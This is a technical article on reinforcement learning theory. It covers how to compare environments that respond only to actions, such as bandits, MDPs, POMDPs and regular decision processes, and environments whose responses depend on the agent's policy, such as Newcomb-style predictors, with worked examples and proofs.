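# Comparing environments that depend on the agent's policy

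## Agents, environments and the assumption that keeps them apart

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from reward. Its theory divides the world into an *agent*, which chooses actions, and an *environment*, which responds to each action with an observation that includes a numerical reward. Theorists often need to know when two environments count as the same. They usually call two environments equivalent if, for every possible policy (a rule for choosing actions), an agent following it would have the same probability of receiving each observation in both.

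The test suits board games and video games. It runs into difficulty when something in the environment can predict the agent, as a person who has read its source code could, or when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Both difficulties come from an assumption that nearly all of reinforcement learning makes about how the agent and environment are related.

### The interaction loop

In a simple example, a player repeatedly pulls the left or right lever of a gambling machine, which pays one coin or nothing after each pull. The left lever pays with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.3. The player is the agent, the machine is the environment, each pull is an action, and the coin or its absence is the observation. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. After two pulls, it might be "left, coin, left, nothing".

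A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each history, the probability of each action. For example, a player might toss a fair coin to choose the first lever, then stay with a lever that has just paid and switch otherwise. A policy is *deterministic* if all its probabilities are 0 or 1, and *stochastic* otherwise. This player's policy is stochastic only because of the first pull.

A policy specifies an action for every history, including histories it would never produce. A deterministic policy for two pulls specifies the first lever, and then a second lever for each of the four possible results of the first round (either lever, coin or no coin), so there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 policies. "Always left" therefore specifies what to do after pulling right. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) even treats agent and policy as the same thing, since the mathematics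 uses no other property of the agent.

The machine is a *multi-armed bandit*, the simplest kind of environment. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines a bandit as an environment whose reward depends only on the latest action. Adding a red or green lamp that the player can see turns the machine into a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the odds on each lever depend on the lamp's colour and pulling the right lever sometimes changes that colour. In an MDP, the next observation depends only on the last observation and the current action.

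If the lamp is taped over, the machine becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). The colour still affects the payoffs, but the player has to guess it from the sequence of coins. Stuart Armstrong, in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018), lists the parts of a POMDP: finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations, a probability distribution over starting states, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the player sees in each state. A POMDP with infinitely many states can represent any environment, as Leike points out, because the history can serve as the state.

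All of these machines are *ordinary environments*, meaning that the odds of the next observation depend only on the history and the action taken.

### A product with two factors

Put a policy π into an ordinary environment ν and every possible history acquires a probability. Write $a_k$ for the k-th action, $o_k$ for the observation that follows it (reward included), and $h_{k-1}$ for the history before that action. The probability of a history of length t is then

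$$\nu^{\pi}(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\nu(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k).$$

The product of the π terms is the policy factor, and the product of the ν terms is the environment factor. For the history "left, coin, left, nothing", the environment factor is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the policy factor depends on which agent is playing.

| Policy | Policy factor | Environment factor | Probability of the history |
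|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, then stay after a win and switch after a loss | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Toss a coin every time | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The middle column of numbers never changes. The machine has definite odds for what the left lever would have done, even for a player who always pulls right and will never see this history.

Because of that constancy, an observer can learn about the machine without knowing how the player chose. Suppose the observer suspects that the left lever pays with probability 0.6. The environment factor would then be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the history is 1.5 times as likely under 0.6 as under 0.8. The ratio is the same whether the player stayed after wins or tossed a coin each time, because the policy factor cancels. Statisticians rely on this when they infer an environment from recorded play. *Full Bayesian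 Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) works it out for Markov decision processes, where the likelihood of the unknown transition probabilities is proportional to the environment factor alone.

The assumption is that the environment factor contains ν, the history and the action but not π, so one can change the policy and leave the rest of the formula as it was. Writing the distribution as a product is not itself an assumption, because the rules of conditional probability allow any joint distribution over actions and observations to be factored this way. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) make this point about a similar product in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, and so they separately require the factors to follow the direction of cause and effect.

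The *Cartesian assumption* is that agent and environment are separate, interact only through actions and observations, and can be combined freely. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. Bill Hibbard uses the phrase "Cartesian dualist perspective" in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), citing earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and Leike calls this the dualistic model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the label to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player.

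### What the assumption permits

Three permissions come bundled together in the Cartesian assumption, and a world can withdraw one of them while leaving the others in place.

One assumption is free combination, which means that any policy can be placed in any environment. Abel and colleagues build this into their definitions. They define an interface as a set of actions and a set of observations, an agent as any function from histories to probabilities over the actions, and an environment as any function from histories and actions to probabilities over the observations. Any agent can therefore be paired with any environment that shares its interface. Free combination also requires that the policy continue to determine the agent's actions, which may not hold for a physical agent. Everitt and colleagues note that an environment which contains the agent might modify the agent's algorithm. The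 agent may then take actions other than the ones it planned, which makes the policy factor wrong from that point on.

The environment is also assumed to receive no information from the agent except its actions. Two players who pull the same levers in the same order therefore face the same odds, whatever policies they follow. Because the dynamics do not change with the policy, a survey such as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) can label its expectations with the policy alone.

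The restriction still allows an environment to contain other agents. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* how to fold the policies of all the other players in a game into a "personal environment" for one player. An ordinary environment can include an opponent who replies to the player's moves, but not one who read the player's program before the game and prepared accordingly.

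Suppose the gambling machine has a scanner that reads the player's program, and the left lever pays with probability 0.8 to programs that choose it at least half the time and 0.1 to all others. The same pull after the same history can now have different odds, depending on the player's program. The figure of 0.16 in the table is no longer a property of the machine alone, and an onlooker who wants to learn the odds has to know how the player was choosing. Such a machine is a *policy-dependent environment*, one whose observations or rewards depend on the policy behind the action as well as on the action, and the scanner is its *predictor*.

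Finally, the assumption lets us define the set of policies without reference to any particular environment. The set contains every function from histories to action probabilities, including those that need more memory than a given environment could hold and those that no computer could follow. The usual definition of equivalence compares environments over this whole set, though one could object that the set is too large.

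### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into print in 1969, and Neal (2026) gives a careful recent statement of it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A predictor examines a participant, who then faces two boxes. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds a million dollars or nothing. The participant may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the participant chooses, the predictor has put the million in the opaque box if it expected the participant to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected them to take both. Nobody can change the contents afterwards, and participants have good evidence that the predictor is usually right.

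Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem. The structure of the problem is a separate question, and it depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that in most versions the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy, and the participant cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Such a version can be written as an ordinary MDP in which taking one box yields the million with one fixed probability and taking both yields it with another, so the policy need not appear.

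Bell and colleagues study a predictor that forecasts the agent's policy. Suppose two participants both take both boxes, one with certainty and the other because of a coin toss. They have the same history and take the same action, yet the coin-tosser had a better chance of finding the million, because the predictor could foresee the coin toss but not how it would land. No function of history and action alone can reproduce this difference.

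The policy-reading version breaks the rule that only actions reach the environment, but leaves the other two permissions intact. The predictor can be given any policy, and Bell and colleagues define the outcome for every pairing of action and policy, including actions the policy never takes. The policies are all the ways to divide probability between two choices, and the predictor has no influence on this set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) similarly describes the general case as a challenge to the standard assumption that the environment is fixed independently of the policy.

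Neal argues that a predictor who exploits statistical patterns among people could already be accurate enough to bring the main theories of rational choice into conflict, although near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Neal is disagreeing with the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who called a version with a 90% accurate predictor "science-fictional". Software is much easier to predict. A program can behave pseudo-randomly, but anyone who has its source code can work out or estimate the probabilities it acts on. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do in hypothetical situations.

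### Agents inside their worlds

A predictor removes one of the three permissions, but an agent that is physically part of its world can lose all of them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, Alexei can hold all of it in his head, and he is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function that takes her actions as inputs, and the action she chooses is itself a fact about the world that contains her.

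Emmy is an *embedded agent*, a physical or computational part of the world she acts in. Her world is bigger than she is, so it may contain copies or reliable predictions of her, and then it responds to more than her actions. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage or rewrite whatever computes her policy. She also has to fit inside the world, which limits the policies she could have. The standard theory is far from satisfying this limit. AIXI, which Demski and Garrabrant present as a good theory of Alexei, considers all computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it.

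Emmy's alternative actions are also a problem. If she can work out her own behaviour in advance, she gives probability zero to every action she will not take. The probability of any outcome conditional on one of those actions is then undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the agent's model always give each action some positive probability. This keeps the conditional probabilities defined, but it builds in doubts about her own conduct that an agent like Emmy might not have.

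The range of policies in a comparison matters even when nothing in the environment predicts the agent. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe an environment with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and the agent sees a noisy reading at each step. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions requires infinitely many belief states, because longer runs without a reset keep producing new ones. If the agent is a simple controller that never goes more than two steps without a reset, finitely many states are enough to predict everything that will actually happen. Two situations that some sequence of actions would distinguish may therefore be indistinguishable under the actions this controller takes.

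In principle, we can give Alexei's controller to another player and see whether two games still look alike. We can't do the same with Emmy, because replacing her changes her world. It is therefore unclear what it means for two environments to be the same under every policy when an environment may respond to the policy itself, may overwrite it, and may have no room for most policies.

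## Comparing two environments that respond only to actions

Take two ordinary environments, μ and ν, with the same finite sets of actions and observations. They are *equivalent under all policies* if every policy gives every finite history the same probability in both:

$$\mu^{\pi}(h)=\nu^{\pi}(h)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every history }h.$$

The definition concerns only what the agent does and sees, so two gambling machines can be equivalent even if they work quite differently. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) applies this idea to a brain's model of its surroundings, which can produce the same observations as the surroundings without having the same structure.

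In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong states the definition using the probability of a later history given an earlier one. He also gives a version limited to the first m turns, and a stronger relation for several agents that share one environment's hidden randomness.

### Four tests with one answer

There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so nobody could check the definition one policy at a time. Fortunately, for ordinary environments, four tests of very different sizes always give the same verdict:

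1. Every stochastic policy produces the same distribution over histories in μ and ν.
2. Every deterministic policy does.
3. Every fixed sequence of actions does. The agent settles its actions beforehand and ignores what it observes.
4. One fully mixing policy does, meaning a policy that gives every action a positive probability after every history.

To prove this, let $\pi(h)$ be the policy factor of a history $h$ and $E_\nu(h)$ its environment factor, so that $\nu^\pi(h)=\pi(h)\,E_\nu(h)$. Each test is equivalent to $E_\mu(h)=E_\nu(h)$ for every history $h$.

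Suppose the environment factors are equal. The policy factor $\pi(h)$ depends only on the policy and the history, so it is the same in both environments. Multiplying both sides by it gives $\mu^\pi(h)=\nu^\pi(h)$ for every policy, and all four tests succeed.

Now suppose that the environments agree on every fixed sequence of actions. For any history $h$, playing exactly the actions in $h$ makes the policy factor 1 in both environments, so $E_\mu(h)=E_\nu(h)$. A fixed sequence is a deterministic policy that ignores its observations, and every deterministic policy is also a stochastic policy. Agreement on all deterministic policies or on all stochastic policies therefore implies $E_\mu(h)=E_\nu(h)$ for every history $h$.

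Finally, suppose that the environments agree under one fully mixing policy. Then $\pi(h)\,E_\mu(h)=\pi(h)\,E_\nu(h)$ for every history $h$. Since $\pi(h)$ is never zero, we can divide by it to get $E_\mu(h)=E_\nu(h)$, which completes the proof. Every step relies on the environment factor not changing with the policy, so the argument fails if the environment responds to the policy itself.

This greatly reduces the number of policies to check. For three pulls of a two-lever machine, there are 21 points at which a player might have to choose, which gives 2²¹ = 2,097,152 deterministic policies. It is enough to check the eight fixed sequences of actions, or a single player who tosses a coin before each pull. Reactive players add nothing because a player can reach a history only by taking the actions in it, and along that history the player behaves like someone who had planned those actions from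 the start.

For example, suppose the left lever of a steady machine pays with probability 1/2 on each pull. On a rigged machine, a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the left lever will always pay or never pay. The right lever is the same on both. A single pull can't distinguish the machines, but the history "left, coin, left, nothing" has an environment factor of 1/4 on the steady machine and 0 on the rigged one. On the steady machine, the fixed sequence "left, left" produces this history with probability 1/4, and the coin-tosser produces it with probability 1/16. On the rigged machine, neither can produce it. "Always right" never produces it on either machine, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because "always right" is neither fully mixing nor the whole set of fixed sequences.

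Equivalent environments may still assign different probabilities to what follows a history that cannot happen. For example, if the left lever never pays a coin, μ and ν can differ on what would happen after it paid one, because no agent will ever see that.

### Conditions on the comparison

The proof assumes that the policy responds only to the recorded history. Suppose a hidden lamp is red or green with equal probability on each round, and the left lever pays with probability 0.8 under red and 0.2 under green. A player who peeks at the lamp pulls left 90% of the time under red and 10% of the time under green. The records don't show the lamp, so this player seems to choose left half the time at random, and the left lever seems to pay with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A machine whose left lever pays 74% of the time regardless of the lamp would have left the same records. But on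 the original machine, the left lever pays only half the time for a player who can't see the lamp.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states that for systems that learn from recorded demonstrations, the records determine an action's effect only if the demonstrator sometimes took that action in the relevant circumstances and had no private information bearing on both the choice and the outcome. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that, for a class of learned models with continuous states, data from one policy determine the transitions for every state and action if the actions still vary once the state is known.

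The theorem also concerns whole distributions over histories, which can differ even when expected rewards are the same. For example, a lever that pays one coin half the time and a lever that pays half a coin every time have the same expected payoff under every policy, but a single pull is enough to distinguish them.

Two environments can give the same expected reward for every deterministic policy but differ for some stochastic ones. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies models that predict the correct long-run reward for a given set of policies, each of which chooses actions based only on the current state. It gives an example of an environment with three states and a model that is right about every deterministic policy and wrong about some stochastic ones. The model is wrong about one action in the middle state, and the error affects the predicted rewards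 only when the agent goes back and forth between the outer two states, which a deterministic policy can't do because it makes the same choice each time it visits a state. The model is still good enough for planning, since Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment.

### Matching states instead of histories

If we know the states inside an environment, we can try to match them directly. An equivalence relation on the states of a Markov decision process is a *bisimulation* if any two matched states have, for every action, the same distribution of rewards and the same probability of moving into each class of matched states. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation matches them. The definition also covers two separate environments. Kiefer and Tang (2020) note in *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* that we can put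 their states side by side in one process and compare the two starting points.

*Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with trajectory equivalence. Two states are *trajectory equivalent* if every fixed sequence of actions gives the same distribution over trajectories from both. How the two relations compare depends on what a trajectory records. If it records the name of each state, trajectory equivalence distinguishes states that differ only in the names of their successors. In the paper's example, one state moves to t or t′ with equal probability and another always moves to t′. Since t and t′ behave identically, the two starting states are bisimilar, but only the first can lead to a trajectory containing the name t.

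So they replaced each state's name with a label that depends only on the rewards available in that state, which makes bisimilar states always generate the same trajectories. The proof is by induction on trajectory length. Bisimilar states have the same rewards and hence the same label, so each label consists of whole bisimulation classes, and two bisimilar states enter each label with the same probability. By the induction hypothesis, what happens afterwards depends only on the bisimulation class entered.

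The converse fails. Castro and colleagues show this with a process of nine states and a single action:

| State | Reward on leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | t₁ or t₂, with probability 1/2 each |
| s′ | 0 | t′ |
| t₁ | 1 | u₁ |
| t₂ | 1 | u₂ |
| t′ | 1 | u₁′ or u₂′, with probability 1/2 each |
| u₁ and u₁′ | 1 | the same state again |
| u₂ and u₂′ | 2 | the same state again |

From either s or s′, the reward sequence is 0, 1, 1, 1, … or 0, 1, 2, 2, …, each with probability 1/2. The labels also match, since t₁, t₂ and t′ all give a reward of 1, so s and s′ are trajectory equivalent.

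We can show that s and s′ are not bisimilar by grouping the states by reward, then splitting any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other group. The states with reward 1 split first, because the process always moves from t₂ to a state with reward 2, does so half the time from t′, and never does from t₁. Then s and s′ split too, because s leads to t₁ or t₂ and s′ leads to t′. The first random step from s determines whether the process will reach a state with reward 2, whereas from s′ this isn't determined until the second step.

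The timing matters to an agent that can see the state. Suppose we add an exit at the middle step that gives a reward of 1.5 on every later step. Starting from s, the agent can take the exit at t₁ and carry on at t₂, so it averages 1.75 per later step. Starting from s′, it learns nothing before it has to choose, so it averages 1.5 whatever it does. Every fixed sequence of actions still gives the same reward trajectories from s and s′. An agent that sees the state uses information that isn't in those trajectories, as the player who peeked at the lamp did.

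Castro and colleagues also close the gap by relabelling. They group the states by their trajectories, use the groups as labels, compare trajectories again and repeat until the groups stop changing. The final groups are exactly the bisimulation classes. In the example, two rounds are enough to separate s from s′, but no fixed number is enough for every process.

The match between s and s′ is also fragile, because they would no longer be trajectory equivalent if t′ led to u₁′ with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for processes without actions. Two states stay trace equivalent under every change to the transition probabilities that adds no new transitions exactly when they stay bisimilar under every such change. If two states are trace equivalent but not bisimilar, some arbitrarily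 small change always makes them stop being trace equivalent. This can happen to bisimilar states too, so bisimilarity alone does not guarantee robustness.

### Hidden states and beliefs

An agent in a POMDP can track a *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states given its history. The current belief state, the action and the observation determine the next belief state, so the hidden branching that separated s from s′ cannot occur between belief states. Castro and colleagues prove that trajectory equivalence and bisimulation coincide for belief states if bisimulation is defined appropriately.

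The *strong* definition is the right one. It requires matched beliefs to give the same probabilities for rewards and observations, and it requires the updated beliefs to match after each action and observation. The *weak* definition loses the link between observations and updated beliefs because it compares the probability of each observation and the probability of reaching each class of beliefs separately. In one example, one starting state produces either ω₁ then ω₃ or ω₂ then ω₄, with equal probability, and another produces either ω₁ then ω₄ or ω₂ then ω₃. The weak definition matches the two states, but comparing trajectories distinguishes them, since ω₁ then ω₃ has probability 1/2 from the first and 0 from the second.

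Beliefs form an infinite set, but there is a finite way to compare two POMDPs. For each action a and observation o, let $M_{a,o}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one hidden state to another under a while producing o. If b is the row vector of starting probabilities and **1** a column of ones, then the environment factor of a history is

$$E(h_t)=b\,M_{a_1,o_1}M_{a_2,o_2}\cdots M_{a_t,o_t}\mathbf{1}.$$

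Everything after b is a column vector with one entry per hidden state. If the two POMDPs have n hidden states between them, at most n of these columns are linearly independent, and every other column is a linear combination of those. So if the two starting vectors agree on a basis, they agree on histories of every length. This linear-algebra technique runs in polynomial time, and Kiefer and Tang trace it to Schützenberger's work on automata. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) gives a randomised version that also outputs a sequence on which the two automata differ.

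### Records from a single policy

Often nobody can run a fully mixing policy, and the only evidence is records from whatever policy was in use. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether such records could ever distinguish two given models. The models are *regular decision processes*, in which a finite automaton updates its state after each action and observation, and the probability of the next observation depends on that state and the next action. The agent never sees the state directly, but the history determines it.

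Two models are *globally* equivalent if every history has the same environment factor in both. By the four-test theorem, this is the same as being equivalent under all policies. Two models are equivalent *relative to a policy* π if their environment factors agree on every history that π can produce. The two relations coincide when π is fully mixing, and otherwise global equivalence is stricter. If two models are equivalent relative to π, every record that π generates is equally likely under both, so no number of these records will change an observer's odds between them.

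Murjani and Patel illustrate this with a planner who avoids a freight route for one period after each late delivery on it. In one model, lateness carries over into the next period, and in another it doesn't. The records can never show which model is right, because the planner never ships on the route in the period after a late delivery, the only time the models' predictions differ. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) finds the same problem with learned world models. A model can be exact about everything the deployed policy encounters and uncertain only about actions that the policy hasn't tried.

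One might hope that visiting every state would be enough. Murjani and Patel refute this with a small *T-maze*. The first observation is a cue, left or right with equal probability, and the agent can then wait or run. Waiting always produces left or right at random. In the *cue model*, running reveals the original cue, while in the *blind model* running also produces a random result. These are the environment factors for the histories that begin with waiting and seeing left:

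| Second action and observation | Cue model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, left | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Wait, right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Run, left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Run, right | 0 | 1/4 |

A policy that always waits reaches each of the cue model's two memory states half the time, so its records cover every state. But they contain only the kinds of history in the top two rows, where the models agree. A single run could rule out the cue model, because seeing left, then running and seeing right, is impossible under that model but has probability 1/4 under the blind model.

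### Searching for a disagreement

Murjani and Patel decide the question in general by running the two automata in parallel on the same actions and observations. Each state of the combined machine, called the *product automaton*, is a pair of states, one from each model. A pair is *disagreeing* if, for some action the policy can take, the next observation has different probabilities in the two models.

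Their main theorem is that two models are equivalent relative to π exactly when π has probability zero of reaching a disagreeing pair and taking the relevant action there. Before the first disagreement, both models assign the same probabilities at every step, so their environment factors are equal. At the disagreement, the factors become different. Conversely, if the environment factors differ for some history that the policy can produce, take the shortest such history. The factors were equal and nonzero one step earlier, so we can divide them out, and the models must assign different probabilities at the last step. The policy factor does not affect the argument, because the agent chooses each action before seeing the observation that follows.

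Comparing the odds one pair at a time avoids a problem with searching for histories whose environment factors differ. These factors are products, and products of different numbers can be equal by accident, as 1/2 × 2/3 and 1/3 × 1 are. No finite automaton can keep track of such coincidences in general, so the search does not give a workable procedure.

The procedure is a breadth-first search that starts from the pair of initial states. At each pair, it compares the two models' odds for each action the policy can take, then adds every pair the policy could reach next. If the odds differ, it returns the pair and the action, which describe the missing experiment. If it runs out of pairs, the models are equivalent relative to that policy at every horizon. Each pair needs only one visit, so the running time is proportional to |Q| × |Q′| × |A| × |O|, where |Q| and |Q′| are the numbers of states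 in the two models, |A| is the number of actions, and |O| is the number of observations.

On the T-maze with the always-wait policy, the search visits three pairs, matching the blind model's single state with the cue model's initial state and its two memory states. In each pair, waiting has the same outcome probabilities in both models, so the search certifies that they are equivalent under this policy. If the policy can also run, the search stops at the pair with the left-cue state, because running there reveals left with probability 1 in the cue model and 1/2 in the blind model. A fully mixing policy allows every action everywhere, so running the search with such a policy decides whether the models are equivalent under all policies.

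This form of the search requires the set of possible actions to be the same after every history. If a policy rules out some actions after some histories, the search needs a third automaton to track which actions are available, and the running time is multiplied by that automaton's number of states. If no finite automaton can track them, the procedure doesn't apply.

Murjani and Patel checked the search against brute-force enumeration of histories on 3,700 pairs of models, 2,500 random and 1,200 built to be equivalent. The two methods agreed on every pair. With about a million state pairs, the search took 4.65 seconds to certify equivalence and about 7 milliseconds to find a disagreement 999 steps deep.

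They then used the search to examine an assumption in earlier work on learning these models from records. Cipollone and colleagues proved in 2023 that their algorithm RegORL learns a good policy if the recorded policy gives different distributions over future histories from any two distinct states that it can reach at the same time step. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) also works with this kind of *distinguishability*. Neither Cipollone and colleagues nor their successors gave a way to check it for a particular policy. Murjani and Patel computed it exactly on four test environments:

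| Environment | How the past matters | Recorded policy | Does the assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | The cue fixes what running reveals | Always waits | No |
| Rotating bandit | The payoff odds rotate after every reward | Always pulls the same arm | No |
| Cheat bandit | Pulling two arms in the right order unlocks the top reward | Never pulls the second of them | No |
| Rotating maze | The orientation changes every three moves | Never moves | Yes, trivially |

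The assumption holds in the rotating maze only because the agent never moves, so it reaches one state at each time step and there is nothing to compare. The search found that the recorded policy could not separate the two candidate models in any of the four environments, including the rotating maze. In the three environments where the assumption fails, the experiment the search identified was enough to make it true.

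These environments are small enough that a policy choosing actions at random would have found the missing experiments. In longer corridors, with two actions and the test that distinguishes the environments d steps away, a random policy performs the right sequence with probability about 2⁻ᵈ. At eight steps that is 1 in 256, while an agent that follows the planned sequence succeeds every time. One fully mixing policy is therefore enough in principle to compare two environments, but the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with how many steps away the difference is.

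### Choosing between states and histories

For environments that respond only to actions, the choice between bisimulation and comparing histories depends mostly on what the agent can see and where the probabilities come from.

- If the agent sees the state and the aim is a smaller model, use bisimulation. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard method, which groups states by reward and splits the groups until they are stable. It finds the smallest exactly equivalent model in polynomial time.
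- If the state is hidden and only the agent's experience matters, compare histories, with linear algebra for a POMDP. Finding that two hidden states are bisimilar is enough to show that they produce the same histories, but finding that they aren't proves nothing, as s and s′ show.
- If the history determines the state, as it does for belief states and regular decision processes, either approach gives the same answer, and searching the product automaton is usually the simplest way to get it.
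- If the records come from one policy, test equivalence relative to that policy before drawing any conclusion about the environment. Check too that the policy had no information that the records omit.
- If the probabilities are estimates, allow a tolerance. Two estimates of the same odds almost never agree exactly, so an exact search of the product automaton will almost never certify equivalence. Murjani and Patel show that if every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth and every real disagreement is at least 0.5, any tolerance between 0.2 and 0.3 gives the right verdict.
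- If an approximate model will do, add up the errors over all the transitions from a state. Even-Dar and Mansour show that a limit on the largest single error can let through a model whose optimal policy does arbitrarily badly in the original, because many tiny errors accumulate. A limit on the total error bounds the loss. Finding the smallest approximate model is NP-hard with either measure.
- If only expected rewards matter, both bisimulation and history comparison are stricter than necessary, and the value equivalence of Grimm and colleagues permits a simpler model.

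## Recognising and modelling an environment that reads the policy

On the gambling machine with the scanner, the environment factor of a history changes with the player's program, so the methods for comparing ordinary environments don't apply. We need to model such a machine with odds that can depend on the policy, and we need a way to tell when an environment requires this kind of model.

### Newcomblike decision processes

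Bell and colleagues take a Markov decision process and add the policy to its two functions. Their *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP) has finite sets of states and actions, a transition function T, a bounded reward function R, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. When an agent with policy π takes action a in state s, the process draws the next state s′ and the reward r from

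$$s'\sim T(s,a,\pi),\qquad r\sim R(s,a,s',\pi).$$

If T and R ignore π, the NDP is an MDP. If it has only one state, it is a *bandit NDP*.

The *action value under a policy*, written $q_\pi(a\mid s)$, is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s while the environment responds to π and π chooses every later action. For example, it can measure the expected reward when a habitual one-boxer takes both boxes once and the predictor does not expect it.

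Bell and colleagues scale down the prizes in Newcomb's problem, so that the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10p. Two-boxing is worth 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which comes to 5 + 10p. The policy's average reward is

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p.$$

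| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing in every row, yet the average reward rises with p. Raising p by 0.1 moves a tenth of the choices from two-boxing to one-boxing, which lowers the average reward by 0.5. It also fills the box 10 percentage points more often, which adds 1 to the value of each action.

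In each state of an MDP, the value of the best policy equals the value of the best action under that policy. Many learning algorithms depend on this relation, the Bellman optimality equation. It fails here because the best policy earns 10, while the best action under that policy is worth 15. An algorithm that keeps moving towards the more valuable action will therefore move towards two-boxing.

An MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but the optimal policy of an NDP can depend on where the agent starts. This is because changing what the policy does in one state can change the probabilities of outcomes in another.

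### A test for policy dependence

Suppose we know, for each policy π, the distribution $P_\pi$ over histories that an agent following π would get. We want to know whether a single ordinary environment could have produced all of these distributions.

For deterministic policies, the condition is that a history must have the same probability under any two policies that choose the same actions along it. It must also have probability zero under any policy that would choose a different action at any point in it. Every ordinary environment meets this condition, because the policy factor is 1 for any policy that takes the history's actions, which leaves only the environment factor.

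Conversely, any family that meets the condition comes from an ordinary environment, which we can construct. Let E(h) be the probability of history h under every policy that chooses the actions in h. For any action a, some policy chooses the actions in h and then a. Under that policy, the probability of h is the sum of the probabilities of its continuations, so E(h) equals the sum of E(hao) over all observations o. If E(h) is positive, the ratios E(hao)/E(h) therefore add up to 1, and we use them as the probabilities of each o after history h and action a. If E(h) is zero, we can use any probabilities that add up to 1.

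With stochastic policies, we have to divide out the policy factor π(h). The family comes from an ordinary environment exactly when, for every history h, the ratio

$$\frac{P_\pi(h)}{\pi(h)}$$

is the same for all policies with π(h) > 0, and $P_\pi(h)=0$ for the rest. The ratio is then the environment factor. The deterministic policies are among those it covers, so the construction above still works.

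In the Newcomb bandit, a history is one choice and one reward:

| History | Probability | Policy factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, 10 | p² | p | p |
| One box, 0 | p(1 − p) | p | 1 − p |
| Two boxes, 15 | (1 − p)p | 1 − p | p |
| Two boxes, 5 | (1 − p)² | 1 − p | 1 − p |

Every ratio changes with p, so no ordinary environment produces this family.

Testing only deterministic policies would have missed this. The only two, p = 0 and p = 1, have no history in common, so the test has nothing to compare. A simple machine that pays 10 for one box and 5 for two boxes fits the results of both.

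That machine also describes a predictor that always foresees the action itself. It gives a policy an average reward of 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, the same as the policy reader. We therefore can't tell the two kinds of predictor apart by their average rewards, but we can by individual rewards. A participant who tosses a coin gets 0 or 15 half the time from the policy reader, and never from the simple machine.

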